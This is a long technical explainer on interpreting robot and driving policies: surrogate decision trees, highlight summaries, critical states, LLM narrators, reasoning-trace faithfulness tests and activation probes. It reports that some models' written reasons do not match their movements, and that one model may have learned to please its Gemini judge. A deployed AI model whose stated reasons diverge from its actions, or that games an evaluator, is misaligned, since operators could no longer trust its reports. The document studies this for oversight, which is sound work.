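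A good follow-up test needs a comparison, because hiding any part of an image may disrupt a network's behaviour. *See like a Robot* (2026) describes a model that receives the position in space of each pixel. Its gradient maps highlighted the target object. Hiding the positions of the target and the robot lowered the success rate on eight tasks, whereas hiding the same number of pixels elsewhere left it at about 52%. Similarly, the canteen operator can cover the red tile for 50 glasses and a tile that was dark on the map for another 50. If the drops stop only when the red tile is covered, the map highlighted the cause. If the map highlights the cup instead, that does not mean the arm is safe to restart.

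## Simpler stand-in models and selected examples of behaviour

A red tile on a screen concerns only one drop, but the canteen operator needs an account of the whole policy to predict what the robot will do on the next shift. A developer can fit a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the network. Alternatively, a program can pick out a few short clips that show people what the robot usually does.

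### Fitting a tree to a policy

The first test in a decision tree for the canteen arm might be whether the hand is above the shelf. If it is, the gripper opens. If not, the next test might be whether the grip force is below two newtons, and so on until every branch ends in an action. To build the tree, a developer runs the network, records the state and chosen action at every step, and uses a standard program to find the tests that best separate the actions.

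If this tree ever controls the arm, its errors can compound like those of a policy learned from demonstrations, because the records cover only states that the network reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Applied to a tree, it works like this:

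1. Run the network and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to all the records collected so far.
3. Let the tree control the robot, usually in simulation, and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute what the network would have done in each of these states, and add the results to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that performs best in a test.

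DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a variant called VIPER, which concentrates on states where a wrong action is expensive. It uses the action value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the network. Each state gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

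where V(s) is the expected reward if the robot follows the network from the start. Suppose that holding on to a glass above the floor is worth 9 and letting go is worth −20. The weight is then 29. If the arm can choose between two routes worth 9 and 8, the weight is 1, so VIPER draws the first state 29 times as often when it fits the next tree.

This made the trees much smaller. To win every point in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and endings), and DAgger needed 7,967.

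Bastani and colleagues wanted to replace the network with the tree, because it is much easier to prove facts about a tree with a program. In a simplified version of Pong, they used a program to check a tree with 31 nodes and found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added a question at the top of the tree and proved that the new tree never loses. The original network didn't have this flaw. If the network had stayed in control, people who used the tree to understand it would have prepared for a failure that was not going to happen. The proof also doesn't cover the network, which may have other flaws.

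### Asking when the robot does something

Most operators would probably rather ask a question than read a decision tree. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers questions such as "When do you open the gripper?" The system observes the robot's controller and fits a model of which action the controller takes in each state. A programmer supplies a list of true-or-false statements, such as "the cup is above the shelf". To answer the question, the system looks for a short combination of these statements that is true in the recorded states where the gripper opened and false in the others. The method works with hand-written rules as well as with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

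The program answers with a condition, which is what the canteen operator lacks. But it can only use statements from the list. If nobody included "the floor tile is dark", it has to describe the early releases some other way. If the tile is next to a pillar, the answer might be "I open the gripper when I am above the shelf or near the pillar." This fits every record. The operator might reroute the arm around the pillar, which would work, and then be surprised when the arm drops a glass above another dark tile.

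A stand-in model can predict another model's output well from something that the other model never uses. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race could help to predict the scores because it is correlated with age and criminal history in the data.

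Newer systems often add a language model. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, fits a decision tree with DAgger and uses a language model to put the tree's decisions into words.

### What 99% agreement can hide

The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the policy. Suppose a tree agrees with the canteen arm's network in 9,900 of 10,000 logged states, a fidelity of 99%. If only 50 of the 10,000 states are hazards, such as a hand close to the gripper, all 50 may be among the 100 states where the tree is wrong about what the network does.

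In general, if F is the fidelity and h is the share of hazards in the log, the agreement in hazards can be as low as

max(0, 1 − (1 − F)/h).

The tree's overall fidelity to the network would have to be at least 99.95% to guarantee 90% agreement in hazards when h, the share of states that are hazards, is 0.5%. Reporting the fidelity for hazards separately is easier. Even if the tree and the network agree in all 50 hazard states tested, they could still disagree in up to about 6% of such hazards (with 95% confidence), or more if the 50 states come from only a few incidents.

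Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a policy has to walk along a row of positions to collect a reward. With 300 steps, the best policy earns 300. A policy that differs from it at a single step earns nothing, while another that differs at nearly every step still earns more than 299. VIPER addresses this by giving more weight to the single mistake that loses the reward, but its weights can't help with hazards that are missing from the records.

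Even a fidelity of 100% shows only that the tree and the network agree in the states that were compared. If the mug was at the 40 cm mark in every logged state, a tree with the single instruction "go to 40 cm" would agree perfectly with a network that follows the mug. An operator who relied on this tree would wrongly predict where the robot would go once somebody moved the mug.

### Clips of the moments that matter

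Instead of summarising a policy in rules, a program can show what the robot did. Watching everything would take too long, and most of it would be dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore select the moments in which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the difference between the expected rewards of the best and the worst action. For the glass above the floor, this is again 9 − (−20) = 29.

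Their program selected the five most important moments from 50 simulated games of Pac-Man, with some of the moves before and after each. A second version compared each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and kept the more important of the two, so that the summary would not show five nearly identical escapes from a ghost.

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The players scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two players without seeing the scores, then chose one to play for them. They earned a ten-cent bonus if they picked the better player. The table shows the factor by which the first kind of summary raised the odds of a correct choice. For example, if people chose correctly half the time with random clips, a factor of 2.4 would raise that to 71%.

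| Comparison | Participants | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important moments against the first moments of play | 40 | 12.1 |
| Important moments against random moments | 40 | 2.4 |
| Important moments against random moments, repeated | 48 | 3.1 |
| Varied important moments against random moments | 48 | 5.2 |
| Varied against plain important moments, two weakest players only | 48 | 4.2 |

The first moments of play were particularly misleading because the best player took more risks early on, and some participants expected it to get caught. An operator who watches only a new robot's first ten minutes could make the same kind of mistake. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to how well they chose. In the first experiment, when they compared the players with 400 and 2,000 games of training, they chose better after seeing important moments than after seeing random ones, but felt no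 more confident.

The formula can exaggerate a moment's importance, because the worst of many possible actions may be something the robot would never do. Suppose an arm can hold a glass (worth 9), hold it slightly higher (8.9) or throw it across the room (−50). The importance is 59, although the arm's only real choice is between two almost equally good ways to hold the glass. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the difference between the best and second-best actions, which here is 0.1. Moments rated as important can also be uninformative. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in a small version of Pac-Man they included positions right next to the food, where nobody would need guidance.

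### Showing what a robot considers critical

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use similar moments to help people decide when to take over from a robot. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average action:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold. For policies without action values, they call a state critical if the policy's choice of action there is nearly certain, meaning that the entropy of π(a | s) is below a threshold. They trained their driving policies with an extra reward for acting randomly, so that these policies become predictable only where the action matters.

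Suppose the operator sees a list of the canteen arm's critical states. If the list includes holding a glass above the floor, and the arm keeps its grip there, the operator can leave the arm alone in that situation. If that state is missing from the list, the arm may not have learned that letting go there is a problem, and the operator should be ready to stop it.

In the first experiment, 72 people judged a policy that plays Pong. One group read only that it wins 95% of the time. The other five groups saw sets of critical states, and four of these sets contained a deliberate error. People trusted the policy significantly less if it took a wrong action in a critical state, but not if an important state was missing from the set. That is worrying for operators, because noticing a missing state is the harder part of the method and the part that would reveal the dark tile. Almost half of those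 who saw a correct set still said they would take over in a similar situation that the policy could handle.

The second experiment used two simulated driving policies that crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps. The worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states of each policy, ten random states, or a minute of driving. Only those who saw critical states said significantly more often that they would take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also trusted the worse policy less, but that difference was not significant. Participants answered questions about traffic scenes and never had to actually take control of a car.

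### What past runs leave out

A summary made from recorded runs can show only what happened in those runs. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, there is a 5% chance that 50 simulated runs include the failure. If nobody put a tall glass or a dark tile in the simulation, the chance may be zero. Amir and Amir think summaries should also convey how often each situation occurs, which an operator cannot tell from five clips.

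The selection can also hide weaknesses. *HIGHLIGHTS* relies on the policy's own action values, and a badly trained policy's values may not mark a dangerous moment as important. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the resulting clips as representative of an agent's best performance and argues for showing its limitations as well. Some clips do show failures, though, and participants in the Pac-Man study noticed that the weakest player got caught by a ghost.

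Many VLAs learn only from demonstrations and have no action values, and certainty is a poor substitute. The policy that always moves the hand to 40 cm is completely certain in every state, so all its states would count as critical. It is certain because the demonstrations were all alike, not because of what would happen if the hand went elsewhere.

### The case for policies that people can read

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the original. So any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, and people don't know where. A surrogate with 90% fidelity misdescribes the original model in 10% of cases.

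She also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. In data from a Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of this proposal in which the organisation using the opaque model would have to prove that no such alternative exists.

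The argument overreaches in one respect, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "The arm never moves faster than 0.2 m/s when somebody is within a metre" could be true of a network without reproducing any of its movements, and it might be all a bystander needs. The argument is much stronger against surrogates that are supposed to predict every action.

Readable policies for robots can also reduce performance. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree to a network that controls a simulated running robot. The tree earned only 4% less reward than the network, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) limited a tree to at most seven questions in a row, and the tree reliably balanced a simulated pole. But this kind of tree jumps between fixed forces, and the rapid switching could wear out a real motor.

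A decision tree can be hard to understand simply because of its size. VIPER's tree for Pong has 385 leaves, each with its own rule. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot work through such deep trees. A program can still print the questions that led to any one action, and there would be only about nine if the tree is well balanced. An operator could read them in a few seconds, but they would explain only that action, not the whole policy.

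Developers can make trees smaller by minimising

share of wrong actions + λ × number of endings.

With λ = 0.01, an extra ending has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth keeping. If hazards make up 0.5% of the states, a branch that deals only with hazards can reduce the error by at most half a point, so the program would remove the branch that the operator most needs. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes trees by other methods, but any method that judges a branch by average agreement has this weakness. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares trees, networks and other types of policy using proxies for how easily a person could work out the action by hand. These proxies are easy to obtain, but they can't establish whether an operator would predict the robot correctly.

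### Readable policies for robots with cameras

A decision tree that tests whether pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6 is no easier to understand than a network. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in Pong by giving the tree seven numbers, such as the position of the ball and the speed of the paddle, instead of the images the original network received. There is no such list of everything that might influence a canteen robot, and a tree that isn't given the colour of the floor can't reveal that the network responds to it.

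Rudin's examples of equally accurate readable models mostly use tables of meaningful facts. She believes image models can also be made readable in some ways without losing accuracy, but none of the cases she worked on involved a robot that turns camera images into movements.

*ConceptTree* (2026) describes a system that turns what the robot senses into named concepts, then uses a decision tree to choose the next skill from them. In the canteen, the concepts might include "gripper holds a cup" and "cup is above the shelf", and the skills might be "carry" and "release". An operator can change one concept and run the tree again to see whether the choice changes. The answer is exact for the tree, because the tree itself makes the decision. But if a dark tile causes the system to wrongly detect "cup is above the shelf", the tree will correctly show this as the reason for releasing the cup, and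 the operator will still have to find out what caused the error. The tree also explains only the choice of skill, not how the fingers move.

Sheidlower, Aronson and Short (2024) acknowledge in *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models of Robot Behavior* that it may be impossible to make a general-purpose robot model readable in this way. They propose a model that generates a separate small policy for each task. In 64 simple tasks on a simulated grid, one generated policy earned an average reward of 0.77 out of 1, and a majority vote of 16 policies earned 0.89, compared with 0.20 for random actions. These policies are still neural networks that nobody can read. But teaching the robot to wipe tables would leave its policy for carrying cups unchanged, so what an operator had learned about how it carries cups would still apply.

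Engineers can also place a readable rule between an opaque policy and the motors. For example, a speed limit near people applies to any movement the network outputs, and an operator can understand it without a surrogate. The limit depends on a sensor that detects people. If that sensor uses a neural network, somebody has to find out when it fails.

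## Explanations in words: narrators and reasoning traces

Most operators would probably rather read a sentence than a heatmap or a decision tree, and a language model can write sentences about any robot. These can come from a narrator or a reasoning trace. A narrator is a second model that describes the robot's behaviour from its logs, like the model that may have written "The cup slipped." A reasoning trace is text that the robot's own model writes before the robot acts, describing the scene, the planned action and the reason for it. Developers often offer the trace as an explanation of the movement that follows.

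A narrator's text and a reasoning trace can look identical on a screen, but only the trace can influence the movement. The network computes the movement from an input that includes the trace, so the trace could be the real reason for the movement. Strictly speaking, this makes the trace part of the policy instead of a post hoc explanation. But the input also includes the camera image and the instruction, and the network may compute the movement from those alone.

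### What narrators assume

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues generate their inspection robot's messages from templates, which a program fills in with the robot's heading, its predicted path and objects from a list. A language model can answer many more questions, but it can also mention objects that aren't there, such as a barrel.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tests how much information about a robot a language model needs to explain its behaviour correctly. In a simulated building, an engineer robot clears rubble and a medic robot treats the victims underneath. The robots follow either a "rescue" strategy, dealing with rubble and victims as they find them, or a "search" strategy, exploring the rooms first. The researchers wrote these strategies by hand, so they knew the right explanation for every move. In some situations, both strategies lead to the same next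 move.

GPT-4 had to explain such moves. In one version, it received only a description of the task and the current situation. In another, it also received a sample of the robot's recorded states and actions. In a third, it received a decision path instead of the sample. A decision path is the list of questions and answers that leads to the move in a decision tree fitted to the robot's behaviour. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the right strategy, with 20 explanations per cell.

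| What GPT-4 received | Robot was rescuing | Robot was searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current situation only | 70% | 0% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 assumed that a robot in a building full of victims was there to rescue them, even when it had the recorded states and actions. This sensible guess made its explanations of the rescuing robot look fairly good. Adding the decision path corrected the assumption for the searching robot, whose path consisted mostly of questions about unexplored rooms. Even then, GPT-4 named the searching robot's exact goal in only 35% of cases.

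A narrator that writes "slipped" for every dropped cup makes the same mistake. Its explanation is right in ordinary cases but wrong about the dark tile, the case where the operator needs help.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the robot's next action from its own explanation. For the searching robot in ambiguous situations, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time when given the decision path and 5% when given recorded states and actions. But when a rescuing robot was about to complete a goal, predictions based on the path were right only 40% of the time. The path covers the current move, and the next one may depend on questions elsewhere in the tree.

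In one study, 29 people from a university predicted a robot's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high with explanations from decision paths as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations from recorded states and actions. This suggests that explanations from states and actions made people worse at predicting than no explanation did. Yet participants liked the two kinds about equally. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but had accepted it anyway, because it could have been true of another robot.

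Participants also marked anything they thought was false. Their marks were not significantly associated with the facts GPT-4 had invented. The odds ratio was 1.6, but its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10. The study is therefore too small to show that people cannot spot invented facts, but it also gives no reason to rely on them to do so.

This kind of narrator is limited by its decision tree, which needs named facts instead of camera images and may not decide as the robot does. The paper argues that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict what a dog will do without knowing how its brain works. That standard is reasonable for an operator who wants predictions, but someone still has to test whether the predictions come true. A narrator that is right about ordinary situations can pass many such tests before an unusual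 one arises.

### How a robot learns to write its reasons

DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion weights, writes reasoning traces. When it has to turn on a stove in a simulation, it first writes a few sentences that describe where the stove, its knob and the arm are, and give rotating the knob as the next goal. It then outputs ten movements, looks at the scene again and writes a new trace.

Robot demonstrations usually come with an instruction but no reasons, so developers have to add them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, gave the language model Gemini a video of each demonstration and its instruction. Gemini divided the task into steps, described each in a sentence and noted when it ended, and people checked the results. The training text then listed the whole plan, the steps already done and the next step. Training minimises

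L = λ₁·L_text + λ₂·L_action,

where L_text is small if the network gives a high probability to the annotated text, and L_action is small if it reproduces the demonstrated movement given the image, the instruction and the text. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, were 0.5.

The training text for a trace therefore also comes from a narrator. Gemini wrote it after watching the finished demonstration, and the person who steered the arm may have had other reasons. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) used a set of about 50,000 driving scenes. They gave GPT-4.1 the path that the human driver went on to take and asked it to explain the logic behind that path. Reviewers checked about 5,000 of these explanations and rejected only two, so the texts gave good reasons for good driving. But L_text rewards a network for writing good reasons even if its own movements don't depend on them,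 and L_action rewards the right movement however the network arrives at it.

Developers often train the model further with reinforcement learning, where the reward may depend only on how well the robot moves. To see how this affects the model's written reasoning, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared, on 200 scenes, the driving model Alpamayo before and after this training. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often predicted the driver's path better even where its reasoning had not changed or had become worse.

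### Faithful and consistent traces

Foutter and colleagues divide a driving model's trace into three steps. The model describes the scene (z₁), gives a reason for a manoeuvre (z₂) and names the manoeuvre (z₃), such as "turn right". It then outputs a path a. They call the trace mechanistically faithful if changing it changes the action accordingly, and if there is no other route from the observation o to the action. For the last step of the trace, this means

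p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′).

The term do(z₃ = z₃′) means overwriting the manoeuvre, for example replacing "keep lane" with "turn right". The car then has to turn right, even though the camera image and the earlier steps still suggest keeping the lane. A change to an earlier step has to pass through the later steps to reach the action.

Taken literally, this definition is too strict for any real robot. Its right-hand side does not contain the observation, but a car that turns right still needs the camera image to locate the road. A workable version would let the image determine how sharply the car turns, as long as the image cannot change the decision to turn.

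Testing for mechanistic faithfulness takes many interventions, which makes it hard to use as a training goal. Foutter and colleagues therefore train for consistency, which a judge can assess by reading the trace and looking at the scene and the path:

F = R(o, z₁)·R(z₁, z₂)·R(z₂, z₃)·R(z₃, a)·R(z₂, a).

Each R is 1 if its two parts fit together and 0 if they don't, so F is 1 only if the trace passes all five checks. The last check compares the path directly with the stated reason. It catches cases where the stated manoeuvre is suitable and the car roughly carries it out, but in a way that does not fit the reason.

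A mechanistically faithful trace always passes, at least with a perfect judge, because each step follows from the one before. But an unfaithful trace can also pass. Suppose the policy that always moves the hand to the 40 cm mark also writes "The mug is at the 40 cm mark, so I will move there." This trace fits the scene and the movement in all 50 recordings, although the hand would go to the same place if there were no mug. The fault appears only when somebody moves the mug. Then either the text still gives its position as 40 cm and no longer fits the scene, or the text gives the new position and the hand doesn't go there.

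### Consistency on the road and in front of hazards

Foutter and colleagues trained several versions of a driving model on American scenes and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The first version learned only from annotated demonstrations. The others added reinforcement learning with different rewards. One reward depended on trajectory error, the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's. Another compared the model's text with reference reasoning. A third combined trajectory error with the output of a critic, a smaller model trained to carry out the five checks. The table shows the percentage of traces that passed.

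| Training | All five checks | Description fits scene | Reason fits description | Manoeuvre fits reason | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Trajectory error | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Reference reasoning | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Consistency critic | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

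Even the first version nearly always named a manoeuvre that fitted its stated reason. The manoeuvre and the reason are both text, and language models are good at making one sentence follow from another. But it described the scene correctly less than half the time, and its path fitted its reason even less often. Someone reading only the text would find a coherent argument in almost every case but could not tell from it where the car was going.

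The critic helped most with the two checks on the path, and the model's trajectory error was only about 4% higher than in the version trained on trajectory error alone. However, Gemini both produced the critic's training labels and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce traces that Gemini rates highly. On 100 traces, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. An error in any of the five checks can change the overall verdict, so the differences between versions are more informative than each version's percentage.

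The tests were also open-loop, meaning the model proposed a path for each recorded scene but the car never drove it. So they could not show how well the text fits once small driving errors compound.

In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist to 66 of the German scenes. A model succeeded if its trace mentioned the hazard, its path responded to it, and the two were consistent. The version trained with the critic succeeded in five scenes (7.6%), and the other three models, including a newer Alpamayo, each succeeded in about three (4.5%). This difference is too small to show that the critic helps with hazards.

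The separate results for text and movement are perhaps more useful to an operator. The version trained with the critic chose a suitable path in 21 scenes, but in 16 of these the text did not respond properly or did not fit the path. A trace that omits a hazard therefore does not prove that the robot missed it. The opposite happened with a falling cyclist, when the version trained on trajectory error wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. None of the models had been trained on artificial images, so they might do better on real hazards.

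### What happens when somebody edits the trace

Overwriting the text tests directly whether it affects the movement. Song and colleagues did this with driving models that also receive the car's speed, its past positions and its route as text. They scored each planned path over three seconds on a scale up to 100:

| Version of the model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| With images and reasoning | 92.56 |
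| Same model, with its decision replaced by an incompatible one | 92.39 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.58 |
| Trained without reasoning or images | 92.92 |
| Trained with images and reasoning, but without speed, past positions or route | 54.56 |

The model drove just as well with the wrong decision in its trace, and a model given no images did no worse than one given them. These models had learned to continue the car's recent movement, much as the braking car in the dashboard example had learned to follow the lamp. Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways part of the recorded movement and left the images unchanged. In every case they inspected, the model wrote correct reasons for turning one way and planned a turn the other way. In most traffic, the car's movement over the last few seconds predicts the next three so well that reasoning can add little, so this experiment may understate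 what a trace can do in unusual situations.

Results from robot arms are more mixed. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so only words determine what the arm should do. They replaced object names in the instruction, in DeepThinkVLA's trace or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table comes from 600 simulated runs.

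| Instruction | Trace | Success at the original task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last row, the trace was the only input that still named the original task, and it raised success by 47.8 percentage points. So the trace clearly affects what this arm does. It is not the only influence, though, or the success rate would have returned to about 97%. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points, but it was 38. In an earlier set of runs, wrong objects in the trace lowered success by only 3 to 6 points in the three groups of LIBERO tasks where more of the task can be inferred from the scene. The experiment covers one model in simulation, and the edited traces were formatted slightly differently from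 the model's own, which might have affected the size of the differences.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports other experiments with the same model, in which the success rate was 93.0% with the usual trace and 92.7% with an empty one. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but both can be true if the model falls back on the instruction when the trace is empty, while wrong text can pull it away from the instruction. The trace could then influence the arm without being needed for most movements.

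*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) made smaller edits, such as changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding" or "grasp" to "release". The actions changed, but often not in the way the new text called for. Removing the trace changed the action in 18.6% of cases, and gibberish changed it in 22.2%. Gibberish has no meaning to follow, so a changed action alone does not show that a robot follows its reasons. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found something similar in two of four driving models, AutoVLA and ORION, whose paths depended more on the presence or wording of the text than on the manoeuvre it described.

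GraspVLA, a model for gripping objects, is at the other extreme. According to Trinh and colleagues, an earlier experiment paired its traces with instructions for other tasks, and the arm did the task in the trace 94% of the time and never did the task in the instruction. An operator therefore cannot use experience with one robot to judge another robot's trace. The supplier would have to edit the new model's traces and report what the robot did.

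Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, tested a trace without changing its content. Their model writes several reasoning steps before each action, starting with the task and a plan and ending with details such as the visible objects. They stopped it after the first i steps, forced it to act and measured

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the forced action Aᵢ and the action A that follows the complete trace. If the two are the same, the score is zero and the remaining steps made no difference. A high score suggests that they mattered.

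The score was notably low when the model had to act without writing any reasoning, so its action was already close to the final one. Duan and colleagues think this is because they started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off partway changed the action more than leaving it out altogether. That could mean the later steps matter, but the model had never seen a half-finished trace in training, and the interruption itself might have disturbed it.

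### The case for traces

One argument for traces is that they can improve robots' performance. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of a plain π0 by 12%, while a version trained to write plans was affected much less. Another argument is that an operator can correct the robot in words. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Michał Zawalski and others, who invented this kind of trace for robots. When people gave feedback on the text once per attempt, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. For the canteen operator, changing "release the cup" to "keep holding the cup" would be much easier than retraining a network. But anyone who can edit the text can also make the robot do the wrong thing, so the supplier has to control access to it.

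Correction works only if the text affects the movement, but reasoning text can improve performance even when it doesn't. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends distinguishing between language used in training, for planning on the road, and for explanation afterwards. Writing reasons during training may teach a network things about scenes and tasks that it can later use without writing anything. *TacitVLA* (2026) lists several robot models that benefited from training on reasoning text and then worked without it. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that longer or more detailed reasoning does not help by itself, and that the training text has to be reliable and relevant to the action.

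Writing traces slows robots down, which gives developers a strong reason to leave them out. According to *TacitVLA*, robots that write traces make 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same kind of model without them. Duan and colleagues measured about five seconds per step for an ordinary trace. They found that 91.6% of the plan stayed the same from one step to the next, so they reused old text. They also wrote parts of the trace in parallel, and together these changes cut the time to 2.2 seconds. Letting the robot act while the new text was still being written cut it to 0.7 seconds. On a real arm, this last version succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 64% for the original. But its actions depended on slightly outdated text, and by the early-answer test they depended on it less.

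The fastest version makes a trace harder to use as an explanation, because the sentence on the screen may have changed since the arm chose its movement. Few operators could read the traces fast enough anyway, because ten arms that each write one every two or three seconds produce three to five per second.

In *DRIFT* (2026), a driving system, the text is optional. During training, a small module learns to imitate the internal signals of a language model that reasons about the scene, and the part that plans the path learns only from this module. The owner can switch the language model off without affecting how the car drives. If the language model runs only occasionally, the module takes over in between. Text that the language model writes while the module is in use, or purely for display, would be a narrator's account of a path the car planned without it.

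Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are too coarse for controlling motors, since one sentence such as "pick up the cup" has to cover many separate movements. Their model instead reasons in lists of numbers, which it never turns into words. On LIBERO-PRO, its average success with moved objects was 39.3%, compared with 26.8% for π0.5, and it also did better on two real robots. If this approach becomes common, the best robots may have no reasoning trace that operators can read.

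### Making a robot do what it announced

A trace can also be useful if the robot's actions reliably match the written plan, whatever causes them. In *Do What You Say*, the written plans were correct in all the familiar tasks, but the arm did not always follow them. Most failures were of this kind. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would grasp the cream cheese instead.

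Wu, Li and colleagues therefore added a check before each step of the plan. The model proposes ten movement sequences, a simulator predicts where each would lead, and GPT-4o checks whether the predicted final image matches the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised success by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks. With a different camera position and background, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points more than with the next-best method. The check cannot help if none of the ten sequences fits the plan.

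All these tests took place in simulation, where copies of the same simulator could predict the results almost perfectly. A real arm would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of the canteen, and either could be wrong about a wet glass. GPT-4o also made mistakes about small details, such as whether the gripper was holding an object.

For an operator, such a check would make the first part of the Machinery Regulation's "what it is going to do and why" more reliable. It would not test the "why", because a movement can match the plan without following from the reasons given for it. The check also covers only where a movement ends. If the plan is to put a glass on the shelf, a sequence that gets it there passes, even if the arm swings the glass past somebody's head.

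## Reading and changing a robot model's internal activity

To find out why a robot moved as it did, engineers with access to its network can examine the numbers it computes between the camera image and the motor commands. A VLA has dozens of layers, each turning one long list of numbers into another. These lists are the model's internal activity. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, the activity changes with every new image. If the canteen arm opened its gripper because the network mistook a dark tile for the shelf, the activity should contain some trace of the mistake.

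### Four tools

A probe is a formula that tries to read one fact from the activity. To read the position m of a mug, an engineer records the activity h of one layer in many situations and chooses v and c so that

v·h + c ≈ m.

If the formula also works in new situations, the layer contains the mug's position in an easily readable form.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a small second network that splits the activity into features without any list of what they might stand for. It approximates h by

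ĥ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ,

where each uᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, αᵢ is how strongly feature i is on, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ αᵢ.

Minimising the squared difference keeps the approximation close to the original, and the penalty on the αᵢ keeps most features at zero most of the time. An engineer then looks at the moments when a feature is on and gives it a name, such as "gripper about to close".

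Steering means turning a feature up or down by hand while the robot runs. Activation injection replaces whole layers of activity. An engineer records the activity during task A and then overwrites the network's own activity with it at each step t of task B:

hₜ(B) ← hₜ(A).

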